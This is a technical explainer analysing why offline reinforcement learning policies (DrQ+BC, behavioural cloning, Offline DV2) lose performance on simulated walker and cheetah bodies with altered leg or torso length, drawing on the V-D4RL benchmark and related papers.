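# Why model-free offline reinforcement learning policies lose performance when extrapolated to altered environment dynamics

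## What is an offline policy, and what changes when the dynamics change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. In its usual, online form, the program repeatedly acts, records what follows and adjusts its behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and acts in the environment only after training is over. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) names healthcare, robotics and autonomous driving as fields where this is attractive, because trial and error there is expensive or dangerous.

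Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation, from data collected under particular physics. If a robot's legs, its load or the friction of the floor later change, the same actions have different effects, and the policy usually earns less reward. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) measured this loss on simulated robots with the V-D4RL benchmark. Policies trained without a model of the physics lost around 30% of their performance on average on body shapes outside the range in their data. The paper left the cause and the remedy as an open problem.

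### The walker as a decision process

One of their robots, the walker, comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of physics simulations. It has two legs and moves only in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes its state as a list of 24 numbers for body orientations, torso height and joint velocities. An action is six numbers, the torques at the joints. In the walking task, the walker earns reward for staying upright and keeping close to a target speed.

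The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability of next state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward rule R(s, a);
- a distribution over starting states, ρ(s₀);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Dynamics" here means the transition rule, T. For the walker, T determines where the limbs will be a fraction of a second later, given the current posture and torques. Leg length affects T because a longer leg has more inertia, so the same torque swings it more slowly.

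A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward the policy collects over an episode, and training aims to maximise its expected, discounted form:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

In the Control Suite tasks, an episode's return lies between 0 and 1,000. Lu and colleagues divide this return by ten and report scores out of 100.

Many algorithms also learn a value function, Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It can be written recursively as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action.

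Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with s′ drawn from T and a′ from π

That expectation depends on T, so a value function is valid for only one body. A torque that produces a good stride on short legs may cause a fall on long ones.

The dataset is a list of transitions (s, a, r, s′) recorded while another policy, the behaviour policy, was in control. For V-D4RL, Lu and colleagues first trained controllers on the walker's true joint readings, then ran them and stored camera images in place of the readings. Each transition is one sample of the dynamics, at one state and one action. The dataset contains no direct information about the dynamics at other state-action pairs, so the learning algorithm has to generalise.

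### Cloning, model-free learning and world models

The simplest way to learn a policy from such data is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning with the recorded state as input and the recorded action as the correct output. It ignores rewards. Its errors can accumulate even when the walker's legs are unchanged. Levine and colleagues present a theorem for the favourable case in which every recorded action is optimal. If the cloned policy errs at rate ε on states like those in the data, then over an episode of H steps the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes is C + H²ε, where C is a constant. If the learner could get the correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound would fall to C + Hε. The extra factor of H arises because one wrong torque can put the walker in a posture absent from the data, where the error rate ε no longer applies, and it may not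 return to familiar states for the rest of the episode.

Model-free methods use the rewards but never learn to predict next states. Most of those in this field train two networks, a critic and a policy. The critic estimates Q by fitting the recursion above to recorded transitions, and the policy shifts towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. For offline training, designers add a safeguard, which is either a term that keeps the policy near the recorded actions or pessimism, meaning deliberately low value estimates for actions the dataset does not cover. DrQ+BC, the image-based method that lost performance on new body shapes, uses a cloning term, the first kind of safeguard. Whether it outperforms plain cloning depends on the data. On 100,000 walker transitions, half from a mediocre controller and half from an expert, Lu and colleagues scored DrQ+BC at 86.4 and cloning at 47.7,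 while the data themselves averaged 70.4. On purely expert data, DrQ+BC scored 68.4 and cloning scored 91.5.

A third group of methods learns the dynamics explicitly, using a world model that predicts future states. The algorithm either plans with this model or trains a policy on its predictions. The policy can come to rely on wrong predictions, so Offline DV2, the world-model method in V-D4RL, trains several predictors and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever they disagree. It did best on poor but varied data. When trained on random walker movements, it scored 28.7, while DrQ+BC scored 5.5. The world model is also learned from records of the old dynamics, so having an explicit model is not necessarily an advantage when the dynamics change.

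### A family of walkers

A single Markov decision process describes a single body. To describe many, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a function that assigns to each context c its own decision process, with the states and actions in common:

M(c) = (S, A, T_c, R_c, ρ_c)

The context stays constant within an episode. Hallak and colleagues give the example of diabetes patients, whose age and gender affect their blood sugar but do not change during a measurement. In this general form, the context may alter the reward as well as the dynamics.

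An older and narrower formalism fits the walker better. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) keeps the reward rule the same and lets only the transition rule vary, as T(s′ | s, a, θ). Its example is an agent that swings bats of different lengths and weights. The aim is the same for every bat, swinging any one bat is an ordinary decision process, and the parameter θ stays fixed during a swing. The parameter is "hidden" because the agent is not given its value. For the walker, θ (or c) is leg length.

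This makes it possible to say exactly what changes. Under a given policy, the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions is

p(s₀, a₀, s₁, …) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T_c(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

When the legs get longer, only the factors T_c change, not the factors π. The same policy therefore produces different sequences of postures, which give it a different return, J(π, c).

However, the return need not fall. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris also varied the mass and length of a pole that a moving cart has to keep upright. For every variation, the best policy was to push the cart in the direction the pole was falling. A policy loses performance under new dynamics only to the extent that its actions are no longer good ones.

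Cameras add a complication. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, extended the hidden-parameter formalism to image observations, on the assumption that each image belongs to exactly one underlying state. But a longer leg also looks longer. In V-D4RL the policy's input therefore changes together with the physics, and a fall in return could come from either. Zhang and colleagues also define a distance between two members of a family:

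d(θ₁, θ₂) = the maximum over s and a of W( T_θ₁(s, a), T_θ₂(s, a) )

W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. By this measure, equal increases in leg length can change the dynamics by different amounts.

### Inside and outside the training range

A test of generalisation needs one set of contexts for training and another for testing. The evaluation is zero-shot if the policy runs in the test contexts with no further training and no data from them. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) still count an evaluation as zero-shot if a policy with memory adapts within an episode to what has happened so far.

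Lu and colleagues made eight versions of the walker, labeled A to H in order of leg length. They trained on equal amounts of data from B, C, F and G. D and E, whose leg lengths fall between those of C and F, are the interpolation environments. A and H are the extrapolation environments, so an "extrapolation" score averages over one walker with shorter legs than any in the data and one walker with longer legs.

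Interpolation and extrapolation differ in whether the test value lies within the range of the training data, not in how far it is from that data. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained on robots with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values and tested at 1.0 and 2.0 times. Both test values are 0.5 away from the nearest training value, but 1.0 lies between the two training values and 2.0 lies above both.

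When more than one parameter varies, a test can fall between interpolation and extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues imagine training in which either friction or gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way, which they call combinatorial interpolation. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 is extrapolation. Not every unseen environment requires extrapolation, however. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026), for example, draws training and test contexts from the same distribution. Such results are evidence about new environments in general, and only indirectly about changes such as longer legs.

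The generalisation gap measures the performance loss as the mean return on the training environments minus the mean return on the test environments. The relative drop is that gap divided by the mean training return. For example, a walker policy that averages a return of 800 on its training bodies and 600 on bodies with longer legs has a gap of 200 and a relative drop of 25%.

Neither number is a clean measure of generalisation. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random does equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. They recommend reporting the gap alongside the test return. The test environments may also be inherently harder. Very long legs, for example, might be difficult to walk on even for a policy trained on them, and part of the gap would then not be due to a failure to generalise.

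### Two meanings of "extrapolation"

Offline reinforcement learning had another use for the word before V-D4RL, and the two are easy to confuse. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, coined "extrapolation error" for a fault in the critic: unrealistic values for state-action pairs that are absent from the data. To update its estimate for a recorded transition, the critic needs a target,

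r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The next state s′ is in the dataset, but the current policy chooses the action π(s′), which may not be. Suppose the recorded walkers only bent the knee gently in posture s′, and the policy proposes a violent kick. The network still outputs a value for the kick. If that value is too high, the update carries the error into the value estimate for the earlier state and action, and the policy moves towards kicking. An online learner would try the kick, fall over and correct the estimate, but an offline learner collects no new data, so the error stays.

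All this can happen even when the robot doesn't change between recording and testing. Fujimoto and colleagues showed it with a standard model-free algorithm on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They tried three datasets: a large and varied one from a million steps of noisy exploration, one that an online learner was filling and learning from at the same time, and one from an expert. In every case, the offline learner did much worse than the policy that had gathered the data. The second result is the most informative, because both learners used the same algorithm on identical data and the offline one still did much worse in every trial. With expert data, the offline learner soon began choosing actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

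The other meaning is the one at issue with the longer legs: a policy runs under dynamics that lie outside the range in the data. A formula from Fujimoto and colleagues, for problems with finitely many states, helps to keep the two apart. The critic's error at a state and action has a source term proportional to

p_M(s′ | s, a) − p_B(s′ | s, a)

where p_M is the true transition probability and p_B its frequency in the dataset. The rest of the error carries over from later states. On an unchanged walker, p_B approaches p_M as records of that state and action accumulate, and the source term vanishes. If the legs grow after recording, p_M becomes the rule for the new body, and no quantity of data from the old one closes the difference. (Fujimoto and colleagues assume a fixed environment; applying the formula to a changed one is a further step, though a short one.)

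A policy can also fail on new dynamics with no critic involved. For example, a cloned policy is trained without a critic and can still fall over when the walker's legs are longer. Even methods such as DrQ+BC use the critic only during training. At deployment, the policy maps images to torques without computing a value, so errors in the critic can affect the long-legged walker only through their earlier effect on the policy.

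Evidence about how a policy extrapolates to unfamiliar actions does not settle how it extrapolates to unfamiliar environments, which has to be tested by experiment. Weltevrede and colleagues note that earlier work links excessive pessimism to poor generalisation to unfamiliar actions, and that it was unclear whether the same holds for unfamiliar environments. Older offline results are of limited help because, as Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, most of the datasets were each collected in a single environment. A method tested only on the body that produced its data may handle extrapolation error very well, but the test doesn't show how it would perform on another body.

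## How does DrQ+BC turn images into actions?

Lu and colleagues made DrQ+BC by adding a behavioural cloning term to DrQ-v2, an algorithm that learns online to control simulated robots from camera images. Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021) introduced DrQ-v2 in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control*. The cloning term comes from TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021) introduced in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* to adapt an online algorithm, TD3, to fixed datasets. *V-Simba* (2026) describes DrQ-v2 as the de facto architecture for many recent image-based algorithms, and *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes TD3+BC as a de facto standard baseline for offline work.

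DrQ-v2 trains online, updating its networks on random batches of stored transitions while it gathers new ones. DrQ+BC updates its networks on batches of 256 transitions from the fixed dataset and gathers no new ones.

### From camera frames to features

A single image shows where the walker's legs are but not how fast they are moving. DrQ-v2 therefore stacks three consecutive colour images, each 84 by 84 pixels, so that the networks can infer velocity and acceleration from the differences between them. Each image has red, green and blue channels, so the input has nine channels. The policy holds each action for two simulator steps, so it chooses 500 actions in a 1,000-step episode.

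During training, the algorithm randomly shifts the images by up to four pixels in each direction. It pads each side by four pixels, repeating the pixels at the edge, and cuts out a random window of the original size. The technique comes from the first version of DrQ ("data-regularized Q"), which *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) presented.

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) give reasons to doubt that the shifts help by teaching the network to ignore where the robot appears in the picture. The camera in these tasks follows the robot, so its position in the picture varies little. Performance on the cheetah, a two-legged running robot, also rose slightly when they turned the shifts off after the first 500,000 training steps.

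Their offline experiment better explains why the shifts help. They recorded 15,000 transitions of random cheetah movement, trained a critic and an encoder on them, and then trained a policy to maximise the critic's values. With shifts, the policy earned a return of 86.5, although the best recorded episode had earned only 10.8. Without shifts, it earned 9.2, even though the critic's training error was ten times lower. The critic trained without shifts had fitted its own noisy, initially random predictions at the expense of the recorded rewards. The shifts prevent this overfitting, but they do not prepare the policy for a new body, because they move the whole walker without changing its proportions.

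The shifted stack then enters the encoder, a small convolutional network that slides filters across the image. *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (2022) lists four layers, each with 32 3-by-3 filters. The first layer moves its filters two pixels at a time. The last layer outputs 32 grids of 35 by 35 numbers (39,200 in all), which a further layer compresses to 50 features. The critics and the policy use these features, written h below, instead of the pixels.

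### Two critics and a three-step target

DrQ+BC trains two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, which take the features in place of the state. Both learn by reducing their squared distance from the same target:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ min( Q₁(h₃, a′), Q₂(h₃, a′) )

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards recorded after three consecutive decisions, and h₃ holds the features of the images recorded after the third. a′ is the action the current policy would take at that point, plus a little random noise. The discount factor γ is 0.99. To keep the target steady, the algorithm computes the last term with copies of the critics that move 1% of the way towards the current critics at each update.

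Suppose the three rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, and the two critics' estimates for the later situation are 49 and 56. The target uses the lower estimate, 49, and after discounting comes to 0.9 + 0.79 + 0.98 + 47.5, or about 50.2.

DrQ+BC uses the lower of its two critics' estimates because a policy trained to maximise estimated value tends to find actions whose value the critic has overestimated. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced TD3, showed that this bias arises in actor-critic algorithms and proposed taking the lower of two estimates to limit it. The protection is only partial in DrQ+BC because the two critics share an encoder and a dataset and can both overestimate the same action.

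Using three recorded rewards instead of one carries information about success back to earlier states faster. Yarats and colleagues found that this sped up learning, and they made three rewards their default, although for the walker they used one reward and batches of 512. Lu and colleagues list three rewards and batches of 256 for DrQ+BC, and their published run commands on Hugging Face also use three rewards.

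In offline training, the second and third rewards in the longer target follow actions that the recorded controller chose, and DrQ-v2 does not correct for this. The critic therefore estimates the return from taking an action, letting that controller make two more decisions, and then switching to the learned policy. If half the dataset is mediocre behaviour, the estimates partly reflect that behaviour.

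### A compromise between value and imitation

In DrQ-v2, the policy network learns to output whatever action the critics value most. On a fixed dataset, this invites the extrapolation error described earlier. Fujimoto and Gu's remedy was to penalise distance from the recorded action. The DrQ+BC policy maximises the average over the dataset of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action and Q is the lower of the two critics' values. (For images, s stands for the features h.) The first term pulls the policy towards actions with high estimated returns. The second pulls it back towards what the recorded controller did. The weight λ sets the balance between them:

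λ = α / (mean of |Q| over the batch), with α = 2.5

If the mean |Q| is 50, λ is 2.5 / 50 = 0.05, so a typical Q of 50 contributes 2.5 to the objective. Without this scaling, the balance between Q and the squared distance would depend on the size of the rewards. Q grows with the rewards, but the squared distance for one torque cannot exceed 4 because torques run from −1 to 1. If every reward doubled, Q would double and λ would halve, so the balance would stay the same.

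With the same numbers, we can calculate how far the policy strays from the data. Suppose that, near the recorded action, the critic's value rises by 10 for each extra unit of knee torque. Moving the torque by δ then raises the weighted value by 0.05 × 10 × δ and adds a penalty of δ², so the best choice is δ = 0.25, an eighth of the full range. The policy copies the recorded torque exactly where the critic's values are flat and moves further from it where they are steeper, whether or not those values are accurate.

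A larger α gives more weight to the critic, even though Lu and colleagues call α a "behavioral cloning weight". In Fujimoto and Gu's experiments on robots with joint readings, values of 2 and 3 performed about equally well. Performance dropped on some tasks at 1, where imitation dominates, and at 4, where the critic dominates. Lu and colleagues tried 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 on their image datasets and found no noticeable benefit from changing the default.

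Both terms improve performance. When Fujimoto and Gu removed the cloning term, performance collapsed on every dataset except some of random movement. With both terms, TD3+BC scored a total of 979 points across 15 datasets, compared with 595 for cloning alone. It also matched the best of the more complicated algorithms in less than half the computing time.

The cloning term was easy to transfer because DrQ-v2 already resembled TD3. Both use paired critics and add clipped random noise to the policy's actions when querying them. DrQ-v2 also uses noise to explore when training online, but offline the noise only smooths the critics' estimates over neighbouring actions.

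### Which loss trains the encoder?

Only the critics' squared error changes the encoder. Neither half of the policy objective does, so the policy has to work with the features that result. This separation is for stability. In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had tried to train an encoder on several losses at once, and traced part of the resulting instability to the policy's constantly changing gradient. They also showed how much depends on good features, since a standard model-free algorithm scored 974 on the walking task from joint readings but only 33 from images.

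The BC baseline has the same policy network and settings as DrQ+BC, but Lu and colleagues trained it only to reduce the squared difference between its actions and the recorded ones. Because BC has no critic, this loss also trains the encoder. BC therefore learns features that help to predict the recorded controller's actions, instead of the features for predicting returns that DrQ+BC learns.

The two methods differ in both the policy's objective and what their encoders learn to extract. If one handles longer legs better, the comparison alone does not show which difference was responsible.

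Features that predict returns well may still leave out much of what is in the image. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which critics received joint readings as well as images and learned from successful demonstrations. On the paper's measure of reliance, two critics trained without an extra loss for visual features scored 0.90 and 0.94 for the joint readings, and 0.09 and 0.06 for the image. The joint readings already predicted progress on the task, so the encoder had little to learn. DrQ+BC has no joint readings and must use its images, but its encoder also learns to represent leg length only to the extent that doing so reduces the critics' error.

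### Where the dynamics enter

Only the critics' target includes the consequences of an action. The policy objective uses a recorded state and action but no next state, and the encoder has no loss of its own.

A recording might show a short-legged walker bend its knee and, three decisions later, stand upright with one foot forward. DrQ+BC uses the rewards and the later images to compute a target for its critics. The critics' error against that target updates both the critics and the encoder, and the critics' values update the policy. The physics therefore affects the policy through an estimate of how good a torque is, and DrQ+BC never learns to predict where the torque will move the leg.

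The recorded actions carry indirect information about the dynamics. For the experiments with altered bodies, Lu and colleagues trained new controllers on the modified walkers, so the cloning term passes on some of what worked for each body, but only for bodies in the dataset. DrQ+BC also has no separate input for leg length, so it can adjust to a body only through what the camera shows.

After training, the policy works without the critics and computes

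action = π( f( last three images ) )

where f is the encoder, now without random shifts. The same three images always produce the same torques.

The policy still provides feedback control. If a longer leg swings forward too slowly, the next images show it lagging, and the policy responds to that posture as it learned to with the old bodies. It doesn't predict where the leg should be, so it cannot detect that the leg is slower than expected, and its weights do not change. Three decisions after a stumble, the stack no longer includes images of it, only images that reflect its effect on the walker's posture and motion.

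Such policies can be erratic even on the robot the data came from. Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy for ten episodes and compared the worst episode with the average. Policies trained online performed consistently, while those from every offline method they tested, including TD3+BC, varied widely. TD3+BC policies are deterministic, so randomness in the policy cannot explain the variation. Fujimoto and Gu hypothesised that offline policies generalise poorly to states missing from the data because they are trained without interacting with the environment.

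### Offline DV2, the world-model baseline

Unlike DrQ+BC, Offline DV2 learns to predict what happens next. It adapts DreamerV2, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*. DreamerV2 is built around a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of past images and actions. At each step, the network predicts a compact description of the new situation, then revises it using the actual image. It learns by reconstructing images and predicting rewards. A policy and a critic then train on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of predicted states starting from situations in the data. Lu and colleagues train the world model before the policy, and they shortened the rollouts from 15 steps to 5. They attribute the benefit of shorter rollouts to the lack of fresh data, without which the policy learns to exploit the model's errors. They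 also subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the squared disagreement among seven predictors, usually with a weight of 10. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) had instead used such disagreement as a bonus, to encourage an online learner to explore unfamiliar situations. Both Offline DV2 and DrQ+BC have fixed weights at deployment, but Offline DV2's policy acts on the running summary, which can retain information from well before the last three images.

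## How large is the drop, and how much of it is a failure to generalise?

Lu and colleagues measured the drop on two simulated robots, the walker with longer or shorter legs and the cheetah with a longer or shorter torso. The altered bodies came from MTEnv, a library of modified Control Suite tasks. The cheetah's reward is proportional to its forward speed.

Lu and colleagues ordered the cheetah's eight bodies, A to H, by torso length and divided them in the same way as the walker's: B, C, F and G for training, D and E for interpolation, and A and H for extrapolation. They hoped that images would make it easier to generalise, because a camera shows how long a leg is, which joint readings may not. A policy could then in principle adapt to a new body by seeing it.

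Lu and colleagues varied the training data by method to reflect realistic use. DrQ+BC and plain cloning (BC) learned from one million medium-expert samples, or 250,000 per body. Half came from a fully trained controller and half from a "medium" one, the first version saved during training that scored consistently above 50. Offline DV2 learned from 100,000 samples of random movement. An appendix also covers Offline DV2 trained on medium-expert data.

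The table gives their scores out of 100, averaged over six training runs with different random seeds. The last column, calculated from those scores, shows the change from the training bodies to A and H.

| Method and data | Robot | Training (B, C, F, G) | Interpolation (D, E) | Extrapolation (A, H) | Relative change, training to extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ+BC, medium-expert | walker | 90.8 | 91.4 | 65.1 | −28% |
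| DrQ+BC, medium-expert | cheetah | 71.6 | 65.1 | 43.2 | −40% |
| BC, medium-expert | walker | 61.2 | 61.4 | 47.2 | −23% |
| BC, medium-expert | cheetah | 69.7 | 61.3 | 39.6 | −43% |
| Offline DV2, random | walker | 24.4 | 25.3 | 24.9 | +2% |
| Offline DV2, random | cheetah | 31.6 | 31.1 | 31.1 | −2% |
| Offline DV2, medium-expert | walker | 23.2 | 16.5 | 19.8 | −15% |
| Offline DV2, medium-expert | cheetah | 8.2 | 7.2 | 9.6 | +17% |

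### What does "around 30%" mean?

Lu and colleagues report that DrQ+BC's performance fell by around 30% on average in the extrapolation environments. They do not show the calculation, but several methods give roughly that figure. Relative to the training bodies, performance fell by 28% on the walker and 40% on the cheetah, an average of 34%. Relative to the interpolation bodies, the drops were 29% and 34%, an average of 31%. In points, DrQ+BC lost 25.7 on the walker and 28.4 on the cheetah, an average of 27. "Around 30%" is a fair summary of any of these, but it understates the cheetah's loss relative to the training bodies.

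DrQ+BC kept the walker's performance on the bodies in between, but the cheetah lost 6.5 points, or 9%, on D and E. With BC, the cheetah lost 8.4 points there, or 12%. So a cheetah policy can lose some performance on an unfamiliar torso even when the data include both longer and shorter ones.

Lu and colleagues call the gap "slight" in their table caption and "striking" in the text. They say the remaining performance may be adequate, especially compared with a medium (half-trained) policy. That holds for the walker, where DrQ+BC scored 65.1 on the two extreme bodies, which had unfamiliar torsos, and the medium policy averaged 44.0 on the unmodified body. On the cheetah, however, DrQ+BC scored 43.2 at the extremes, below the medium policy's average of 52.4 on the unmodified body, even though DrQ+BC had learned from a million samples, half of them from experts.

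BC and DrQ+BC lost about the same share of their performance, averaging 33% and 34% over the two robots. BC lost 23% on the walker and 43% on the cheetah, while DrQ+BC lost 28% and 40%. This is the cleanest comparison between methods in the experiment, because both learned from the same data with the same policy network. It provides no evidence that the drop is specific to methods with a critic. DrQ+BC still scored higher than BC after the drop, by 17.9 points on the walker and 3.6 on the cheetah.

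### Did the world model really lose nothing?

On random data, Offline DV2's scores hardly changed from one group of bodies to another. This result makes the loss look specific to model-free methods, and Lu and colleagues describe it as a gap that "remains for model-free methods". But Offline DV2 differed from DrQ+BC in other ways besides having a world model. It had a tenth as much data, collected from random movement instead of skilled controllers, and it produced much weaker policies. Any of these differences might affect how much a policy's score drops on a new body.

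Training DrQ+BC on the random data could not have shown much of a drop, because it scored only 5.5 when trained on random data from the unmodified walker, barely more than the 4.2 earned by random movement. Training Offline DV2 on medium-expert data was the better test, and Lu and colleagues concluded from it that the method experienced "no deterioration" on the test bodies of either robot.

Their averages do not quite support that. On the walker, Offline DV2's score fell from 23.2 to 16.5 on the interpolation bodies (D and E) and to 19.8 on the extrapolation bodies (A and H). The drop on D and E is 29%, proportionally as large as DrQ+BC's drop on A and H. On the cheetah, Offline DV2's score fell slightly on D and E and rose on A and H.

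Those differences may well be noise. When Offline DV2 trained on medium-expert data from the unmodified walker, its scores had a standard deviation of 34.4 points across six seeds. With that spread, the standard error of a six-run average (the standard deviation divided by the square root of six) is about 14 points, twice the largest change on the altered walkers. The results therefore don't show whether Offline DV2 deteriorated.

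Offline DV2 scored only 8.2 on the cheetah bodies it had trained on, so it could not have lost the 28 points that DrQ+BC lost. Relative drops correct for this in principle, but at such low scores a change of one or two points is a large percentage.

The cheetah trained on random data is a stronger case. It scored 31.6 on its training bodies, so a 30% drop would have been about 9.5 points. The measured drop was half a point. The spread across seeds was only 2.7 points on the unmodified cheetah, and if it was similar on the altered bodies, a 30% drop would have been easy to see. For the walker trained on random data, the spread on the unmodified body was 13 points, so a 30% drop could have gone unnoticed.

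There is one fairly solid case of a world-model policy keeping its score on bodies outside the training range, but that policy was slow. A gait that earns a third of the available reward may depend less on exact torso length than a fast one does, whatever method produced it. Even after its large drop, DrQ+BC outscored Offline DV2 on A and H, by 43.2 to 31.1 on the cheetah and 65.1 to 24.9 on the walker.

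### The online experiment behind the protocol

Zhang and colleagues devised the A to H protocol for policies that learn online. They built five families of Control Suite tasks, varying a pole's mass, the cheetah's torso size, the friction under the walker's feet, the size of the walker's left foot and the size of a robotic finger. Policies learned from images on B, C, F and G, for about 3.2 million steps in total. They compared six methods, including their own, with ten seeds each.

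Every method did worse on the test environments than on the training environments, but the size of the drop depended little on whether the test environments were inside the training range (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation). Zhang and colleagues left the interpolation results out of their main text because they were "very similar" to the extrapolation results.

This differs from V-D4RL, where performance fell little or not at all under interpolation but a lot under extrapolation. If the online pattern were the general rule, unfamiliar dynamics would be the problem whether they fell inside or outside the training range. V-D4RL suggests that being outside the range matters, at least for its two robots and its offline methods.

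The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference is responsible. One enlarges the left foot, while the other lengthens the legs. The online policies collected their own data, and several of the methods learned a model of the dynamics alongside the policy. Zhang and colleagues' own method also estimates the hidden parameter of each training environment, and in the zero-shot test it uses the average of those estimates for every new environment. It therefore has the same information about D as about A, which could make interpolation and extrapolation look more alike, but this would not explain the same pattern in methods that make no such estimate.

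The letters F, G and H indicate only an order. The protocol does not require H to be as far from G as G is from F. The extreme bodies may be barely outside the range in one family and far outside it in another.

Lu and colleagues wrote that DrQ+BC reached an extrapolation return on the walker similar to the online result, using a million steps of data instead of 3.2 million, but that its return dropped comparatively more. This comparison is loose because the walkers that Zhang and colleagues list for their multitask experiment had to run, while those in V-D4RL had to walk, and similar returns on those two tasks do not mean similar skill.

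### Are the extreme bodies simply harder?

A policy's return on a test body can be low because the policy fails to generalise, because the body is difficult to control, or both. An experiment needs a reference return, from a policy trained directly on the test body, to separate these causes. Lu and colleagues report none for A and H.

With reference returns, the generalisation gap splits into two parts. Let J be the policy's average return and J* the average return of specialists, each trained on the body it is tested on. Then

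J_train − J_test = (J*_train − J*_test) + [ (J*_test − J_test) − (J*_train − J_train) ]

The first part of the drop is how much less the specialists earn on the test bodies than on the training ones, and it measures how much harder the test bodies are. The second part is how much further the policy falls behind the specialists on the test bodies than on the training bodies, and only this part is a failure to generalise.

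Here is the same drop under three assumptions, with invented numbers. The policy scores 90 on its training bodies and 65 on the test bodies, and the specialists score 95 on the training bodies.

| Specialists' score on the test bodies (invented) | Drop due to harder bodies | Drop due to failure to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 | 25 |
| 80 | 15 | 10 |
| 70 | 25 | 0 |

In the last row, the policy is 5 points behind the specialists on every group of bodies, so it generalises perfectly well, but it still has a gap of 25. The measured V-D4RL scores fit all three rows about equally well. DrQ+BC averaged 65.1 on walkers A and H, so at least that much is achievable, but the scores don't establish how much higher a policy could get.

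Some indirect evidence suggests that the extreme bodies are not much harder. DrQ+BC's average on the walker was almost the same for the four training bodies as for the two between them, so leg length seems to make little difference over that range. For difficulty to explain the whole drop, it would have to rise abruptly somewhere beyond B or G. Offline DV2, trained on random data, ran as well on cheetahs A and H as on the others, which shows that those bodies can run slowly, but not that they can run fast. Much of the drop is probably a failure to generalise, at least for the walker, but these scores are not enough to calculate the proportion.

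Researchers have measured reference returns in simpler settings. *Contextualize Me* (2022) trained one general policy on 64 variations of CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and a separate specialist on each variation. The general policy's average return was not much lower than the specialists', but it completed around 40% fewer episodes, even though it had trained on every variation. A single policy for many bodies can therefore fall short of the specialists even when the dynamics are the same as in training, which is why the formula subtracts the shortfall on the training bodies.

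The choice of specialist matters too. The easiest reference for V-D4RL would be the kind of controller that generated the data, which learns online from joint readings. But DrQ+BC scores lower than such a controller even on the body it was trained on. On the unmodified cheetah, the expert averaged 89.1, and DrQ+BC scored 79.1 with the larger of two medium-expert datasets. This shortfall cancels in the formula only if it is about the same on every body. If learning from images is harder on some bodies, a DrQ+BC policy trained on data from A and H themselves would be a better reference.

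*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses an alternative that takes less compute. It rescales the score in each context so that 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the score of a policy trained only on the default context. For the walker, that would mean training a reference policy on the standard body and running it on A and H. The reference policy and the policy being tested would then face the same awkward legs, which removes some of the effect of difficulty. But a policy trained on one body may generalise badly, so a score of 1 would not mean the tested policy had done as well as the body allows. This scale is better suited to showing whether training on several bodies helped.

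### How much of a score is chance?

A reference return sets the top of the scale. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that the bottom also needs to be set, by measuring a random policy's return on the same training and test levels. The experiments used eight games from Procgen, a benchmark with procedurally generated levels, with 200 training levels and 100 test levels.

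Two of the games, Miner and Heist, had nearly identical generalisation gaps of 1.55 and 1.54. In Miner, the trained policy scored 5.93 on the test levels, about five times the random score of 1.17, so it had learned something useful for new levels even though it did somewhat better on the training levels. In Heist, the trained policy showed no measurable skill on the test levels, where it scored 2.88 and random play scored 3.15.

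Random play can also score differently on the two sets of levels. In Heist, it earned 3.54 on the training levels, 0.39 more than on the test levels, so about a quarter of the policy's 1.54 gap between training and test scores could reflect easier training levels rather than anything the policy had learned. After longer training with more copies of the game running in parallel, the gap grew to 3.94 because the policy improved on the training levels while its test score hardly changed.

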